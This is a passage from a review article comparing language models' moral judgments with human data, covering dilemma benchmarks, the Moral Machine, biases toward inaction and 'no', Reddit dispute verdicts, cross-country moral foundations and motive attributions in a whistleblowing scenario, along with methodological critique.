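| People | 7.42 | 7.92 | 0.50 | 1.85 | 0.27 |
| GPT-4 | 8.30 | 9.01 | 0.71 | 0.72 | 0.99 |

The raw effect is the second average minus the first. Like people, GPT-4 blames the machine more, and its raw effect is somewhat larger than theirs. Measured by d, which is the difference divided by the standard deviation, GPT-4's effect looks nearly four times as large as people's. Most of that gap arises because GPT-4's answers hardly vary from chat to chat, which makes its standard deviation small. If its difference were divided by people's standard deviation instead, its d would be only 0.38.

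GPT-3.5 showed no reliable difference in blame between the two versions. The comparison isn't perfectly controlled, because the machine version also introduces a company, which people may be more willing to blame than a driver.

### The first comparisons

In *MoCa*, a 2023 conference paper, Nie, Zhang and colleagues applied this approach to 144 stories about what caused an event and 62 about moral dilemmas, all drawn from 24 cognitive science papers. In one dilemma, a demolition expert sees a teenager about to set off a charge by accident, which would bring a skyscraper down on the teenager, the expert and a crowd. The expert can prevent this only by dropping a cinderblock on the teenager's head, which will kill him. Of the 25 people who answered, 72% said dropping the block was permissible.

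The researchers labeled each dilemma with up to five factors. In this one, the death is a means of saving the others, the act takes personal force, the teenager would have died anyway, and the expert's own life is at stake. The fifth factor is whether the agent acts on the source of the threat or on its victim. They measured each factor's effect by averaging the share of "yes" answers across the stories with each setting of the factor, then subtracting one average from the other.

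Newer models agreed with people more often. The researchers sorted answers into yes, no and ambiguous, and GPT-4 matched people on 41.9% of the moral stories, compared with 26.6% for GPT-2. But calling every story ambiguous would have scored 47%, because people's answers were ambiguous for 29 of the 62 stories. GPT-4 did better than guessing on the clear stories. Given one that people approved of and one that they rejected, it would favor the approved one about 74% of the time.

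One of the models tested was text-davinci-003, whose ratings of short everyday acts had correlated with people's at 0.95 in the 2023 study by Dillion and colleagues. On these dilemmas, it matched people only 20.2% of the time. A model can rank theft below kindness, as people do, and still match their judgments poorly on cases where people disagree with each other.

The factor effects differed more than the overall scores suggest:

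- People found harm more acceptable as a side effect than as a means, but no model showed a clear preference of this kind.
- Only ChatGPT (GPT-3.5-turbo) and GPT-4 shared people's reluctance about personal force.
- People were more permissive when the agent's own life was at stake, while text-davinci-003, ChatGPT and GPT-4 were more permissive when the act benefited others.

These estimates are rough because there are only 62 stories, and those that involve personal force may also differ from the rest in other ways. The subtraction counts any such differences as effects of force. *A moral Turing test* (2026) reports that text-davinci-003 and its predecessor did reproduce the gap between personal and impersonal dilemmas on the scenarios from Greene's 2001 brain-scanning study. But those scenarios are famous, and some of the personal ones propose acts that almost everyone rejects, so a model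 could reproduce the gap without responding to force.

GPT-4's disagreements with people don't seem to come from misunderstanding the stories. Nie and colleagues checked its explanations for ten of the moral stories it got "wrong" and found none that misstated the facts. They noticed instead that the larger models tended to stay passive, even when acting would save more people.

Almeida, Nunes and colleagues (2023), in *Exploring the psychology of LLMs' Moral and Legal Reasoning*, repeated eight published experiments with GPT-4, Claude 2.1, Gemini Pro and Llama 2 Chat. GPT-4's answers were closest to people's, though agreement varied between experiments. Even where the models' answers correlated strongly with people's, the models tended to show larger effects than people did, partly because their answers varied less, as GPT-4's did in the crash example. The researchers had tried to limit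 this by raising GPT-4's temperature, the setting that controls how random its choice of words is.

A third early project, by Jin and colleagues, tested whether models can predict when people think a rule may be broken. Most people accept a rule against cutting in line, for example, but allow exceptions. The project's 2022 dataset, MoralExceptQA, covers three kinds of rule. When the researchers had a model work through questions drawn from theories of moral reasoning before it answered, it beat seven existing models by 6.2 percentage points on F1, which penalizes both misses and false alarms.

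All the models in these three projects are now long out of date, but Sauter and Schirmer's 2026 comparison of 22 newer models found a similar gap between how well models match people's verdicts and how well they match the way those verdicts shift when a case changes.

### The Moral Machine with 52 models

In the Moral Machine, an online experiment, participants chose which of two groups a self-driving car should spare in an unavoidable fatal accident. *The moral machine experiment on large language models* (Takemoto, 2024) gave such scenarios to four models and found that they mostly leaned the same way as people but were more uncompromising. *Large-scale moral machine experiment on large language models* (bin Ahmad and Takemoto, 2025) extended this to 52 models, most of which answered 10,000 or 50,000 scenarios each.

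The scenarios vary nine factors, including species, age, gender, fitness, social status, the number of people and whether they are obeying the law. Several factors can change at once, but the combinations are random, so the effects of the other factors roughly even out when averaged over thousands of scenarios. This method, called conjoint analysis, yields an average marginal component effect (AMCE) for each factor, which is the same kind of difference between averages as in MoCa. If respondents say the car should spare humans in 80% of the choices between humans and pets, and pets in 20%, the AMCE for species is 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6, which is about the value found from people's answers.

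To compare a model with people, the researchers computed the Euclidean distance between their nine effects:

distance = √ Σ (mⱼ − hⱼ)²

Here mⱼ is the model's effect for factor j and hⱼ is people's. The median distance was 0.9 for proprietary models and 1.2 for open ones. The median was also 0.9 for open models with more than 10 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), so size seems to matter more than whether a model is open or proprietary. Larger open models tended to be closer to people (ρ = −0.54).

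Newer versions were not reliably closer to human judgment. Claude Sonnet's distance fell from 1.2 to 0.9 between versions 3 and 3.5, then rose to 1.0 after an update. The 8-billion-parameter Llama's distance rose from 0.8 to 1.6 between versions 3 and 3.1. The January 2024 version of GPT-4 had the smallest distance of all, 0.6, but most of its successors in the GPT-4o and o1 series scored 0.9 to 1.0.

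A distance of 0.9 can be compared with that of a model that chooses at random. Such a model would have an effect of zero for every factor, so its distance would depend only on how strong people's preferences are. Calculated from the article's rounded human values, that distance is about 1.1 to 1.2. By this measure, the typical proprietary model is only modestly closer to people than random choice is.

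That comparison makes the better models look worse than they are, because the distance penalizes exaggerated preferences as much as missing ones. A model whose effects were all exactly twice people's would be as far from them as the coin. GPT-4 mostly shares people's priorities but applies them too rigidly. Its effects were above 0.9 for both species and number, where people's were about 0.6, and it leaned further than people toward women, pedestrians and those who obey the law. It also slightly preferred to spare less fit people, whereas humans prefer to spare the fit. Together, these gaps give a distance of about 0.8, roughly all of the distance reported for GPT-4.

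Other models had some preferences that ran against the human trend. Claude 3 Sonnet and Opus favored less fit people, lower-status people and passengers. The smaller Gemma 2 models preferred to spare the smaller group, and their reported distance of 2.0 is much worse than chance.

*Robustness of large language models in moral judgements* (Oh and Demberg, 2025) objects to the method itself. Oh and Demberg found that renaming the options from "Case 1" and "Case 2" to "(A)" and "(B)" was enough to change models' answers, and conclude that earlier claims about models' moral preferences are untenable. The 52-model study used the labels "Case 1" and "Case 2", so the objection applies to it directly.

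The conclusion probably goes too far for the strongest results. If each kind of group appeared equally often as Case 1 and Case 2, a tendency to choose the first option would push every effect toward zero, so it couldn't produce an effect of 0.9 in favor of the larger group. But it could easily produce the weak preferences of some small models, and perhaps some of the swings between versions, so those swings are poor evidence that an update changed a model's moral priorities. The newest models in the study date from 2024, so the study can't show how current models would choose.

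### Preferring inaction, or preferring "no"

People often judge a harmful act more severely than an equally harmful failure to act, a tendency psychologists call omission bias. The passivity that Nie and colleagues noticed suggests that models might do this too. In *Large language models show amplified cognitive biases in moral decision-making*, Cheung, Maier and Lieder (2025) tested this in GPT-4-turbo, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 and Llama 3.1-Instruct. The models and 285 US adults responded to 13 moral dilemmas, such as whether to allow medically assisted suicide, and to nine problems that set self-interest against the good of a group.

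The models were more altruistic than people in the group problems, but in the moral dilemmas they endorsed inaction more often than people did. *New research reveals hidden biases in AI’s moral advice* (Dolan, 2025) reports that this happened whether or not the action would break a moral rule, so ordinary respect for rules doesn't explain it.

A second study, with 474 new participants, found that the models were also biased toward answering "no", so rephrasing a question could reverse their advice even when the choice stayed the same. People did not show this bias. A third study found both biases again in everyday conflicts from Reddit, such as whether to spend time with a partner or with friends. In an earlier version of the research, Cheung and colleagues name GPT-4o as an exception to the bias toward "no".

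The two biases are easy to confuse. *OMIT the Action*, a 2026 benchmark by Lee, Song and colleagues, includes a story in which a driver has hit a deer and left it suffering. In the first version, a friend will put the deer down only if the driver asks him to, and the question is whether to ask. In the second, the friend is about to do it, and the question is whether to stop him. A driver who wants the deer's suffering to end should answer yes to the first question and no to the second, and one who wants it to live should answer no and then yes. A driver who answers no to both does nothing in either version, and the deer lives in the first and dies in the second.

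Lee and colleagues count answering "no" to both questions as omission bias, but a model biased toward the word "no" would give the same answers. Separating the two biases requires a third question, such as "Will you let your friend go ahead?", for which doing nothing means answering "yes". Cheung and colleagues varied their wording this way, but the OMIT benchmark doesn't, so its scores may combine both biases.

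With that caveat, the OMIT results vary widely between models. Across 218 pairs of cases, Gemma-3-12B answered no to both questions 55% of the time, GPT-4o-mini 45% and Gemini-2.0-Flash 6%. Gemini also answered yes to both questions in 23% of pairs, so its low figure doesn't make it the most consistent model. Larger models did better in all three families that the researchers compared. For Llama 3.1, the rate of double noes fell from 49% with 8 billion parameters to 11% with 70 billion.

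These rates overstate how often the problem would arise in an ordinary set of dilemmas. Lee and colleagues had a model answer in the role of five kinds of moral philosopher, such as a utilitarian and a Kantian, and kept only cases on which the philosophers clearly disagreed. The eight models averaged about 30% double noes on the kept cases but only 12% on a sample of the excluded ones. The benchmark also has no human answers, so it can't show whether the models are more biased than people.

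### Is post-training to blame?

Cheung and colleagues compared three versions of Llama 3.1 to find the cause of the biases. The chatbot version had strong biases toward inaction and toward answering "no". Neither bias appeared in the version trained only to predict text or in Centaur, the version trained on psychology experiments. They conclude that training the model to be a well-behaved assistant introduced the biases.

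This is the most direct evidence available, because the three models share the same initial training. Centaur also has an advantage here that it lacked on the reworded everyday acts. However, the result covers only one model family. A plain text predictor may also show no bias because it was never trained to answer questions and so answers dilemmas almost at random. Centaur helps with this problem because it was trained to answer questions as people do.

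Post-training can't be the only cause, because the two Llama models in OMIT had both been post-trained and still differed greatly. How a model reaches its answer matters too. Lee and colleagues found that double noes became less common on average when models reasoned first, or stated a relevant moral principle before applying it. They became more common when a model gave a tentative answer and then argued against it. The prompts that reduced double noes, which resemble the guided questions of MoralExceptQA, also led some models to answer yes to both versions more often.

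Huang (2026), in *The yes-no bias of large language models reflects answer order and wording*, disputes that the bias toward "no" has anything to do with moral judgment. This is plausible, because *Estimating and Correcting Yes-No Bias in Language Models* (2025) found that models often lean toward one answer on plain factual questions too, where moral caution could not be involved. If Huang is right, the bias would be less interesting as a fact about models' morality, but just as much of a problem for anyone who uses models' yes-or-no answers to predict people's. Huang's account also would not explain the preference for inaction where researchers have controlled for the wording.

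### Are models more utilitarian than people?

bin Ahmad and Takemoto describe the models' emphasis on saving the most lives as a strong utilitarian bias, while Cheung and colleagues found models recommending inaction even when acting would help more people. These results can both be right. In the Moral Machine someone dies whatever the car does, and the model only has to choose whom to spare. In most sacrificial dilemmas, the utilitarian option requires harming someone by acting, and often answering "yes", so a model could care a great deal about numbers and still refuse.

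The CNI model illustrates this. In the earlier invented example, the chance of refusing to cause harm was 56%. Suppose a language model has the same sensitivity to norms but is more sensitive to consequences (C = 0.4, up from 0.3) and has a much stronger preference for inaction (I = 0.9, up from 0.6). Its chance of refusing is then 57%, so a study that counted only refusals would conclude that it was no more utilitarian than people.

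Keshmirian, Baltaji and colleagues looked at these components in *Many LLMs Are More Utilitarian Than One* (2025) by having six models judge dilemmas alone and then after discussion in groups of two or three. In dilemmas that involved harming someone directly, every model found the harm more acceptable after discussion. Groups of people shift the same way, but the cause seems to differ. People become more sensitive to consequences, whereas the models became either less sensitive to norms or more impartial.

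Results also depend on how questions are worded and how researchers handle refusals. Krügel, Ostermaier and Uhl (2023), in *ChatGPT’s inconsistent moral advice influences users’ judgment*, asked the December 2022 version of ChatGPT whether it is right to sacrifice one person to save five. It argued for the sacrifice in some chats and against it in others, depending on small differences in wording or on chance. In *Comparing AI and human moral reasoning* (2026), Barabadi and colleagues gave ChatGPT and Claude Sonnet the same wording, options and scales as human participants, and interpret the models' answers as context-sensitive rather than uniformly biased toward utilitarianism. When a model declined to choose, they told it to pick one of the options. This makes the data complete, but it replaces refusals with verdicts, whereas a study of people would normally treat a refusal as a missing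 answer.

There is good evidence that the larger models of 2023 and 2024 gave more weight than people did to the number of lives when choosing between two groups. This doesn't mean the models were more willing to sacrifice someone. Calling a model "utilitarian" without saying which of these tendencies is meant is more confusing than helpful.

### Main effects and interactions

The effect of one factor can also depend on another. Suppose that when a death is a side effect of saving others, 80% of people accept it if no physical force is involved and 70% accept it if force is involved. When the death is a means of saving others, 60% accept it without force and 30% with it. Force then lowers approval by 10 percentage points in the first setting and 30 in the second. Its main effect is the average of the two drops, 20 points, and the interaction is the difference between them, also 20 points.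 A model whose approval fell by 20 points in both settings would match the main effect exactly but show no interaction.

Cui, Li and Zhou (2025) checked this on a much larger scale by repeating 156 published psychology and management experiments with GPT-4, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and DeepSeek-V3. Each model reproduced 73–81% of the main effects but only 46–63% of the interactions. The models' effects were also often larger than people's, as in the crash example and the eight experiments of Almeida and colleagues. The models were less successful at replicating experiments on socially sensitive topics, including ethics.

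Part of the shortfall may come from the original experiments. Interactions need larger samples than main effects to detect reliably, so some published interactions may not replicate with new human participants either. Moral psychologists still need to study interactions, such as the extra weight that people in Western countries give to force when the death is a means. A model might correctly predict that people dislike pushing someone to his death but be little help in finding out when they dislike it most.

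## Where people disagree with one another

In a typical post on the Reddit forum Am I the Asshole, the writer asks whether they were wrong not to pay for a brother's graduate school. Readers reply with one of five labels, which *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models* (2026) lists in its instructions to models: the poster is to blame, the other party is, both are, neither is, or the post leaves out something essential. Many people judge each case, and they often disagree, so researchers can test whether a model can estimate how divided people are.

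### Verdicts on everyday disputes

MINT Lab's *Language Model Moral Competence* describes these posts as messy and closer than ready-made scenarios to how people actually reason about morality. In *Normative Evaluation of Large Language Models with Everyday Moral Dilemmas*, Sachdeva and van Nuenen (2025) asked seven models to judge more than 10,000 of them. Each model was fairly consistent with itself, but the models agreed poorly with one another. How well a model agrees with the crowd on everyday disputes therefore depends a good deal on which model a researcher picks.

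Russo and colleagues used 1,618 dilemmas on which people had given 51,776 verdicts, or about 32 per dilemma. For each dilemma, they measured the gap between the percentage of people who found the behavior acceptable and the percentage of a model's answers that called it acceptable. Of the ten models, none newer than early 2025, OpenAI's o1 had the smallest average gap, at 23 percentage points. GPT-4o-mini's was 25 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet's was 29. A panel that drew its answers from all the models had a slightly smaller gap, at 22.

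These averages are hard to interpret without a baseline, and even the best models barely beat two simple ones. The dilemmas fall into five groups of nearly equal size, from those where 50–60% of commenters agreed to those where 90–100% did. A program that answered "acceptable" exactly half of the time, without reading anything, would miss by about 5 points in the most divided group and about 45 in the most united one, averaging about 25. A program that always gave the majority's verdict would also average about 25, missing by about 45 points in the most divided group and about 5 in the most united.

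The models matched people well when nearly all commenters agreed. In the most divided disputes, the gap between models and commenters rose to about 34 points for the GPT models and 30 for the panel, and even the best models often kept giving the same verdict, usually "acceptable". Part of this rise is arithmetic, because a judge who always gives the same answer matches fewer people as opinion nears an even split. The result therefore shows that the models' repeated answers don't reflect how divided people were, but not that the models judge disputed cases badly.

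The way the comparison was set up probably adds to the gap. Commenters read the original post and assigned blame, while the models read a retelling by GPT-4o-mini and decided whether the behavior was morally acceptable. These questions can have different answers, because someone can act within their rights and still be "the asshole" in the forum's terms.

### A narrower set of values

Russo and colleagues also compared the reasons people and models gave. They used a language model to identify the values in each rationale, then grouped the 3,783 resulting expressions into 60 values, such as honesty and care. Nine of the ten most common values were the same for people and models, but the top ten made up 81.6% of the models' mentions and only 35.2% of people's. Autonomy accounted for 22.3% of the models' mentions, compared with 5.5% of people's.

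Inclusivity, communication, child welfare and emotionality were among the values that models underused most. In the graduate school dispute, for example, a model's response might focus on the poster's freedom to spend the money as they like, while commenters might also ask how the poster broke the news and how hurt the brother was.

Some of this narrowness is unsurprising, because the comments on each dilemma came from about 32 people, while each set of model rationales came from a single model. The 60 categories are also fuzzy. The automatic grouping behind them scored 0.09 on a measure where 1 means clearly separate groups and 0 means overlapping ones. However, four of the five people who then revised the groups arrived at the same final list. Fuzzy categories would blur people's and models' reasons alike, so they probably don't explain such a large difference.

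The researchers then tried to widen the models' range with a method called Dynamic Moral Profiling. Before each answer, they gave the model a few values to weigh, drawn at random according to how often commenters invoke them on that topic. The average gap in verdicts fell from 22 points to 8, and from 31 to 5 in the most divided disputes. Profiles built from the six broad categories of moral foundations theory brought no improvement.

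The 5-point figure looks slightly too good, because even 32 random verdicts drawn from a crowd's exact split would miss that split by about 7 points on average. The method also requires a large collection of human comments, and the researchers drew the values from the same dataset they tested on. The result shows that models can apply values they are given, which is a different ability from predicting how opinion divides without that help.

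### Who the forum's voters are

The forum has more than 22 million subscribers, but they are not a sample of any population. Russo and colleagues note that it overrepresents people who are online, expressive and comfortable sharing personal experiences in public. Few commenters state their age or gender. They choose which posts to answer and can read earlier replies first, so their verdicts aren't independent the way survey answers are.

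If 70% of commenters side with the poster, it doesn't follow that 70% of Americans would, let alone 70% of people worldwide. Commenters also hear only the poster's side of the story. A model that perfectly reproduced the forum's verdicts would be tracking how the forum's regulars respond to an account by someone with a stake in the dispute.

Russo and colleagues tested whether a mismatch in demographics explained the models' errors. In one version, they told the model to answer as a Reddit user of a certain age and gender, using ages and genders that users had reported. In another, they estimated commenters' age, gender and politics from the other forums where they posted. The average gaps were 29 and 27 points, no better than GPT-4o-mini's without a persona.

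### Asking for the split directly

All of these methods treat a model's repeated answers as if they came from different people, which makes the predicted spread too narrow. Suppose 60% of people agree with a statement, 25% are neutral and 15% disagree. The best guess for any randomly chosen person is "agree", so 500 such guesses give a predicted split of 100% agreement. The total variation distance, the share of people who would have to change their answers to match the prediction, is 0.40.

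Randomness in a model's answers doesn't solve this problem, because it reflects the model's uncertainty about the next word, which need not match how much people differ. Post-training probably narrows the range of answers further by rewarding the kind that raters prefer.

The alternative is to ask a model how people's answers are split. In their 2026 preprint, Dillion and colleagues compared several ways to predict this split on their 144 moral scenarios. In repeated sampling, each model rated each scenario 500 times. In the "shares" method, they asked the model once what proportion of people would choose each number from −4 to 4. In the "mean and SD" method, they asked for the average and standard deviation, then used these to build a bell curve cut off at the ends of the scale. A hybrid method averaged the "shares" and "mean and SD" predictions. The table gives each method's total variation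 distance from people's answers, so lower is better.

| Method | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4o-mini | GPT-5 | Qwen-3-32B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repeated sampling | 0.65 | 0.61 | 0.54 | 0.63 |
| Shares | 0.47 | 0.38 | 0.27 | 0.55 |
| Mean and SD | 0.32 | 0.34 | 0.30 | 0.37 |
| Hybrid | 0.35 | 0.31 | 0.27 | 0.39 |

Repeated sampling was the worst method for every model on this measure. Asking GPT-5 what share of people would give each answer cut the distance in half, but 27% of people would still have to change their answers to match its prediction. Asking for shares worked less well with weaker models. Qwen gave usable shares for only 81 of the 144 scenarios. The shares from Qwen and GPT-3.5 were also worse than repeated sampling by earth mover's distance, which also counts how far apart the answers are.

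A bell curve has only one peak, so it can misrepresent answers to disputed questions. If half of the people rate an act −3 and half rate it +3, a bell curve with the exact mean and standard deviation will still place most answers in between. The total variation distance between the predicted and actual distributions would be about 0.80. Dillion and colleagues also tried a longer prompt that asked about two peaks and the shape of the curve, but it did worse on average than the simple one.

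Repeated sampling also did worse when the prompt told the model to answer as one randomly selected participant, in the team's tests on the International Social Survey Programme's 32-country family survey. For all countries combined, GPT-4.1's distance was 0.52 with repeated sampling, compared with 0.13 when it estimated the shares. The earlier prompt's request for the model's own rating, with no mention of other people, therefore does not fully explain why repeated sampling did worse. The survey data came out after the model's training ended, but this was the fifth survey in a series, so GPT-4.1 may have learned the results of earlier ones.

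### What a model's confidence indicates

A model's confidence might also reflect how much people disagree. After each moral rating, Dillion and colleagues asked the GPT models how confident they were, from 1 to 7. GPT-5 was less confident about scenarios on which people disagreed more (r = −0.44). The relationship was weaker for GPT-4o-mini (−0.32) and GPT-3.5 (−0.22). Yet GPT-5's confidence was unrelated to its error (−0.02).

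These two results are compatible because people can disagree strongly about an act whose average rating is easy to guess, and they can agree about an act that the model rates too harshly. GPT-5's low confidence is therefore a modest sign that people disagree, but a rating it gives with high confidence may still be wrong.

Asking directly about disagreement works slightly better. GPT-5's estimates of the standard deviation correlated with the actual values at 0.53. Confidence was less useful in the survey data. GPT-4.1's confidence was only weakly related to disagreement within countries (−0.15), and on the 36 questions for all countries combined, its errors tended to be larger when it was more confident (0.35).

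### From countries to individuals

GPT-4.1 also estimated the average answer to each survey question in each country, and its estimates correlated with the real averages at 0.60. This figure pools 1,151 averages, one for nearly every combination of question and country. Some family questions get higher average answers than others almost everywhere, so a model could get a fairly high correlation by giving each question the same estimate in all 32 countries. The 0.60 therefore isn't evidence that GPT-4.1 can predict how countries differ. A stricter test would check, for each question, whether the model ranks the countries correctly.

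The model's accuracy varied by country, but not simply by whether the country was Western. Its typical error was about 0.5 points for the United States and 0.9 for Japan, and the five countries with the largest errors also included Denmark, France and Greece. Meta's Llama-3.3-70B had its smallest errors for India and South Africa. These results cover only family values, which are one part of morality, and 32 countries with established survey programs, which do not represent the whole world.

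Predicting individuals is much harder. In persona prompting, a researcher asks a model to answer as a person with stated traits. Dillion and colleagues did this with Llama for 16,000 participants, 500 from each country. They gave it each participant's sex, age, country, education, employment, religion and type of home area, and asked it to answer the 36 questions as that person. Its answers correlated with the participants' own at 0.28, and its typical error was about 1.4 points.

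Llama's limitations don't fully explain this result. Two retired Catholic women in the same Polish town may disagree about whether mothers of small children should work, and no predictor could tell them apart using only these seven traits. The best possible score is unclear, but it must be well below 1.

Llama estimated average moral judgments more accurately for South Africa and India than for any other country, yet both were among the five countries where it predicted individuals' judgments least accurately. One possible reason is that people within these countries disagree more with one another.

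Combining the answers Llama gave as different people came closer to the real split than repeated sampling did (a distance of 0.37, compared with 0.55). Asking Llama what share of people would give each answer came closer still, at 0.24, and took one question instead of thousands. Asking directly therefore seems to be a better way than persona prompting to estimate how a population divides.

### Moral foundations in the United States

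Family questions can't show which kinds of wrong a model takes most seriously. For that, researchers often use moral foundations theory, which Haidt and his colleagues developed to explain why people disagree about morality. It divides moral intuitions into a few kinds, called foundations. Kirgis (2025), in *Differences in the Moral Foundations of Large Language Models*, used six, each with its own sort of violation:

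- care: a teenage boy laughs at an amputee;
- fairness: a student copies a classmate's exam answers;
- loyalty: an employee jokes with competitors about his company's bad year;
- authority: a girl takes the car after curfew against her father's orders;
- sanctity: a man has sex with a frozen chicken before cooking it;
- liberty: a man tells his fiancée to switch to his political party.

In the United States, liberals tend to put more weight on care and fairness, while conservatives tend to value the moral foundations more equally. Kirgis had 21 models from six companies rate 116 violations of these foundations from 0 (not at all wrong) to 4 (extremely wrong). He compared their ratings with those of a US sample from a 2015 study.

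The models ranked the foundations roughly as people did. But on average they rated violations of care, fairness and liberty as worse than people did, and violations of loyalty, authority and sanctity as less bad. The gap was largest for loyalty. For almost every company, the larger and more capable models were further from the US average, while the models from Meta, DeepSeek and xAI were closer to it.

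Haidt's theory implies that a learner with only text should have the most trouble with acts that repel people on sight. The sanctity results fit this, but the larger gap for loyalty doesn't, because few people are disgusted by a disloyal employee. GPT-3.5 made a similar mistake in 2023, when it failed to condemn coaches who rooted for the opposing team. Kirgis suggests that loyalty often conflicts with honesty, which companies directly train their models to value. This is plausible but untested, and he acknowledges that his data can't show which stage of training causes the differences.

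*AI Psychometrics* reports nearly the opposite result. Its models put more weight on authority, loyalty and purity (another name for sanctity) than politically moderate Americans did. It used the Moral Foundations Questionnaire, in which respondents rate how relevant various concerns are to deciding what is right, whereas Kirgis had models rate how wrong particular acts were. Kirgis cites 2024 research by Nunes and colleagues in which models gave inconsistent results on these two kinds of test. For example, a model can endorse loyalty as a principle but not judge a disloyal employee harshly. The two studies also used different models and human samples. Given these differences, the claim that language models lean liberal is better supported for their ratings of particular acts than for their stated principles.

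### Estimating the values of 48 countries

A model whose own ratings lean one way might still accurately predict what other people value. In *Moral Stereotyping in Large Language Models* (PNAS, March 2026), Aliah Zewail, Alexandra Figueroa, Jesse Graham and Mohammad Atari tested this with a newer version of the moral foundations, which splits fairness into equality and proportionality (rewards that match merit) and leaves out liberty.

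*Scientists tested AI's moral compass* (Dolan, 2026) describes how 90,802 people in 48 countries rated statements about the six values from 1 to 5. The researchers then asked GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4o how the average person in each country would answer the same questions, repeating each question ten times. They ran similar tests on Llama and Gemini Pro.

The models overestimated how much moral concern people express in Western countries such as the United States, Canada and Australia, and underestimated it in countries such as Nigeria, Morocco and Indonesia. They tended to overestimate concern about care, especially in Western countries, and to underestimate concern about purity in most places. Their estimates were least accurate for the Middle East and Sub-Saharan Africa. Zewail and her colleagues call this stereotyping, because people show the same pattern of errors when they judge groups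 other than their own.

The researchers found the same pattern when they switched to a theory that treats morality as a set of ways to cooperate, with data from 63 countries, so the pattern doesn't depend on the moral foundations. Dolan also reports that the human data, which the team collected online, may overrepresent educated and globally connected people. If so, the real averages in some countries could be further from the models' estimates, or closer.

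Rating habits may also affect the result, because people in some countries choose high numbers more readily than people in others, whatever the question. A model that doesn't adjust for this would seem to underestimate their moral concern on every value. But these habits can't easily explain why the models overestimate some values and underestimate others within the same country, so they probably account for only part of the result.

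*EvalMORAAL* (2025) also found a regional gap when it compared 20 models with the World Values Survey in 55 countries and a Pew survey in 39. The best models matched the surveys closely overall, but agreement was higher for Western regions than for others. *Exploring Cultural Variations in Moral Judgments with Large Language Models* cites an evaluation of 107 countries in which telling a model which culture to consider reduced cultural bias for 71–81% of them but failed for the rest.

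### Changing the language

Most of these prompts were in English, so a model might do better if prompted in the language of the people concerned. Zewail and her colleagues tested this with 4,666 new participants in nine countries where English is not the main language, using translated surveys and prompts in languages such as Arabic, Spanish and Urdu. The models still underestimated the moral values of the non-Western populations.

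Vicario, Bilancini and Boncinelli (2026) compared one multilingual model's civic and moral evaluations in several languages with two large values surveys. The model's answers changed with the language, but the changes did not reproduce the real differences between countries. The answers matched the surveys best for countries that psychologists call WEIRD (Western, educated, industrialized, rich and democratic). So a model that answers differently in Arabic and English may look culturally sensitive without being any closer to what Arabic speakers think.

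The test of this kind that covers the most languages uses the Moral Machine's self-driving car dilemmas, which Jin and colleagues extended to 107 languages in 2024, according to MINT Lab. But a language is only a rough stand-in for a culture, since Spanish or Arabic speakers in different countries can hold quite different views. Oh and Demberg's objection is also more serious here. If changing the label "Case 1" to "(A)" can alter a model's choice, translating the whole dilemma might too, and that change could look like a cultural difference. Researchers would need several translations into the same language to separate the effect of translation from that of culture.

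### Whose judgment a model matches

Each of these studies measures "human judgment" in a different group of people, so a model's agreement with one group is evidence only about that group. The high correlations on short scenarios mostly come from comparisons with US adults who take online surveys. The Reddit comparisons use the verdicts of people who choose to judge strangers, and even the 48-country survey reached only people online.

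A model's own verdicts probably most resemble those of the majority of Western, English-speaking internet users, with a tilt toward care and fairness and away from loyalty. The regional comparisons and Kirgis's ratings both support this. However, Llama's accurate averages for India show that a model's estimates of other people's views need not follow the same pattern. The newest model with a stated version in these tests is GPT-5, from August 2025, and later models may differ.

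A model's verdict can also differ from its estimate of public opinion, and the estimate is the better guide to disagreement. A psychologist who wants to know how Nigerians divide over an act should name the population, ask what share holds each view, and check some of the estimates against real people's answers, because the models' errors are largest where survey data are scarcest. Someone who asks a chatbot for moral advice gets a single verdict. When people split 55 to 45, even a verdict that matches the majority view contradicts the judgment of nearly half of them.

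## Reasons and motives behind matching verdicts

A model may give the same verdict as most people for reasons that few of them share. Researchers look for such differences by asking people and models what an agent wanted, or which principle a verdict is based on.

### A physician who reports a colleague

*Human-like moral judgments conceal divergent motive attributions in large language models* (Xiaoyan Wu and Jean-Claude Dreher, 2026) reuses an experiment by Franziska Brotzeller and colleagues. In the experiment's scenario, Dr Schmitt, a hospital physician, bills a health insurer for services that patients never received. A colleague, Dr Bauer, finds out and either keeps quiet or reports it to the hospital's compliance department, the authorities or a national newspaper. Each participant read one version and rated statements about Dr Bauer from 1 (strongly disagree) to 6 (strongly agree).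 Twelve statements were about motives, such as wanting to do the right thing, to help others or to humiliate them, and 16 were about character.

The human ratings came from two samples. The original researchers recruited 125 people through a university mailing list and a psychology magazine's website, and the second sample had 742 people from an online panel. Wu and Dreher gave the same materials to five models, none newer than 2025. For each sample, each model responded to every version 200 times, answering as people whose age, gender and student status roughly matched that sample.

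Participants in the smaller sample rated Dr Bauer's character highest for telling the compliance department, then the authorities, then the newspaper, and lowest for staying silent. DeepSeek-V3, GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro ranked the options in the same order. The open OpenAI model gpt-oss-120b rated the top two almost equally, and Llama-3.1-8B rated telling the newspaper and staying silent almost equally. The models' motive ratings matched the participants' less well. The table shows how average motive ratings changed between silence and disclosure of any kind, for the smaller sample and the models that received its materials.

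| Rating | People | GPT-4o | gpt-oss-120b | DeepSeek-V3 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Character | +1.23 | +2.27 | +2.61 | +1.12 | +2.21 | +0.62 |
| Duty | +2.55 | +3.62 | +3.93 | +1.74 | +4.95 | +0.62 |
| Wish to help | −0.01 | +2.60 | +3.52 | +1.74 | +2.15 | +0.65 |
| Self-interest | −0.80 | −0.73 | −3.07 | −1.06 | −2.76 | −0.31 |
| Hostility | +0.66 | −0.15 | −0.38 | −0.20 | +0.49 | +0.26 |

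When Dr Bauer reported the fraud, people gave higher ratings for sense of duty but not for the wish to help anyone. Every model gave higher ratings for both. The 95% confidence interval for the change in people's ratings of the wish to help is −0.50 to 0.48. Four models' changes are far outside it, and Llama's is just outside. The larger sample's averages show the same pattern, with changes of about −0.1 for the wish to help and +0.8 for hostility.

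The hostility result is less uniform than it looks in the table, because most of the rise among people came from the newspaper version. People's average hostility rating was 2.06 for silence, 1.98 for telling the compliance department and 3.68 for telling the newspaper. Between silence and the newspaper, Gemini's rating rose by 1.12 points and Llama's by 1.08, about two-thirds of the rise among people, while the other three models' ratings hardly changed. With the larger sample's materials, Gemini's rise was about the same, but Llama's shrank to 0.20. Gemini's ratings therefore seem to reflect that going to the press can look like an attack on a colleague.

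### Why rescaling would not remove the difference

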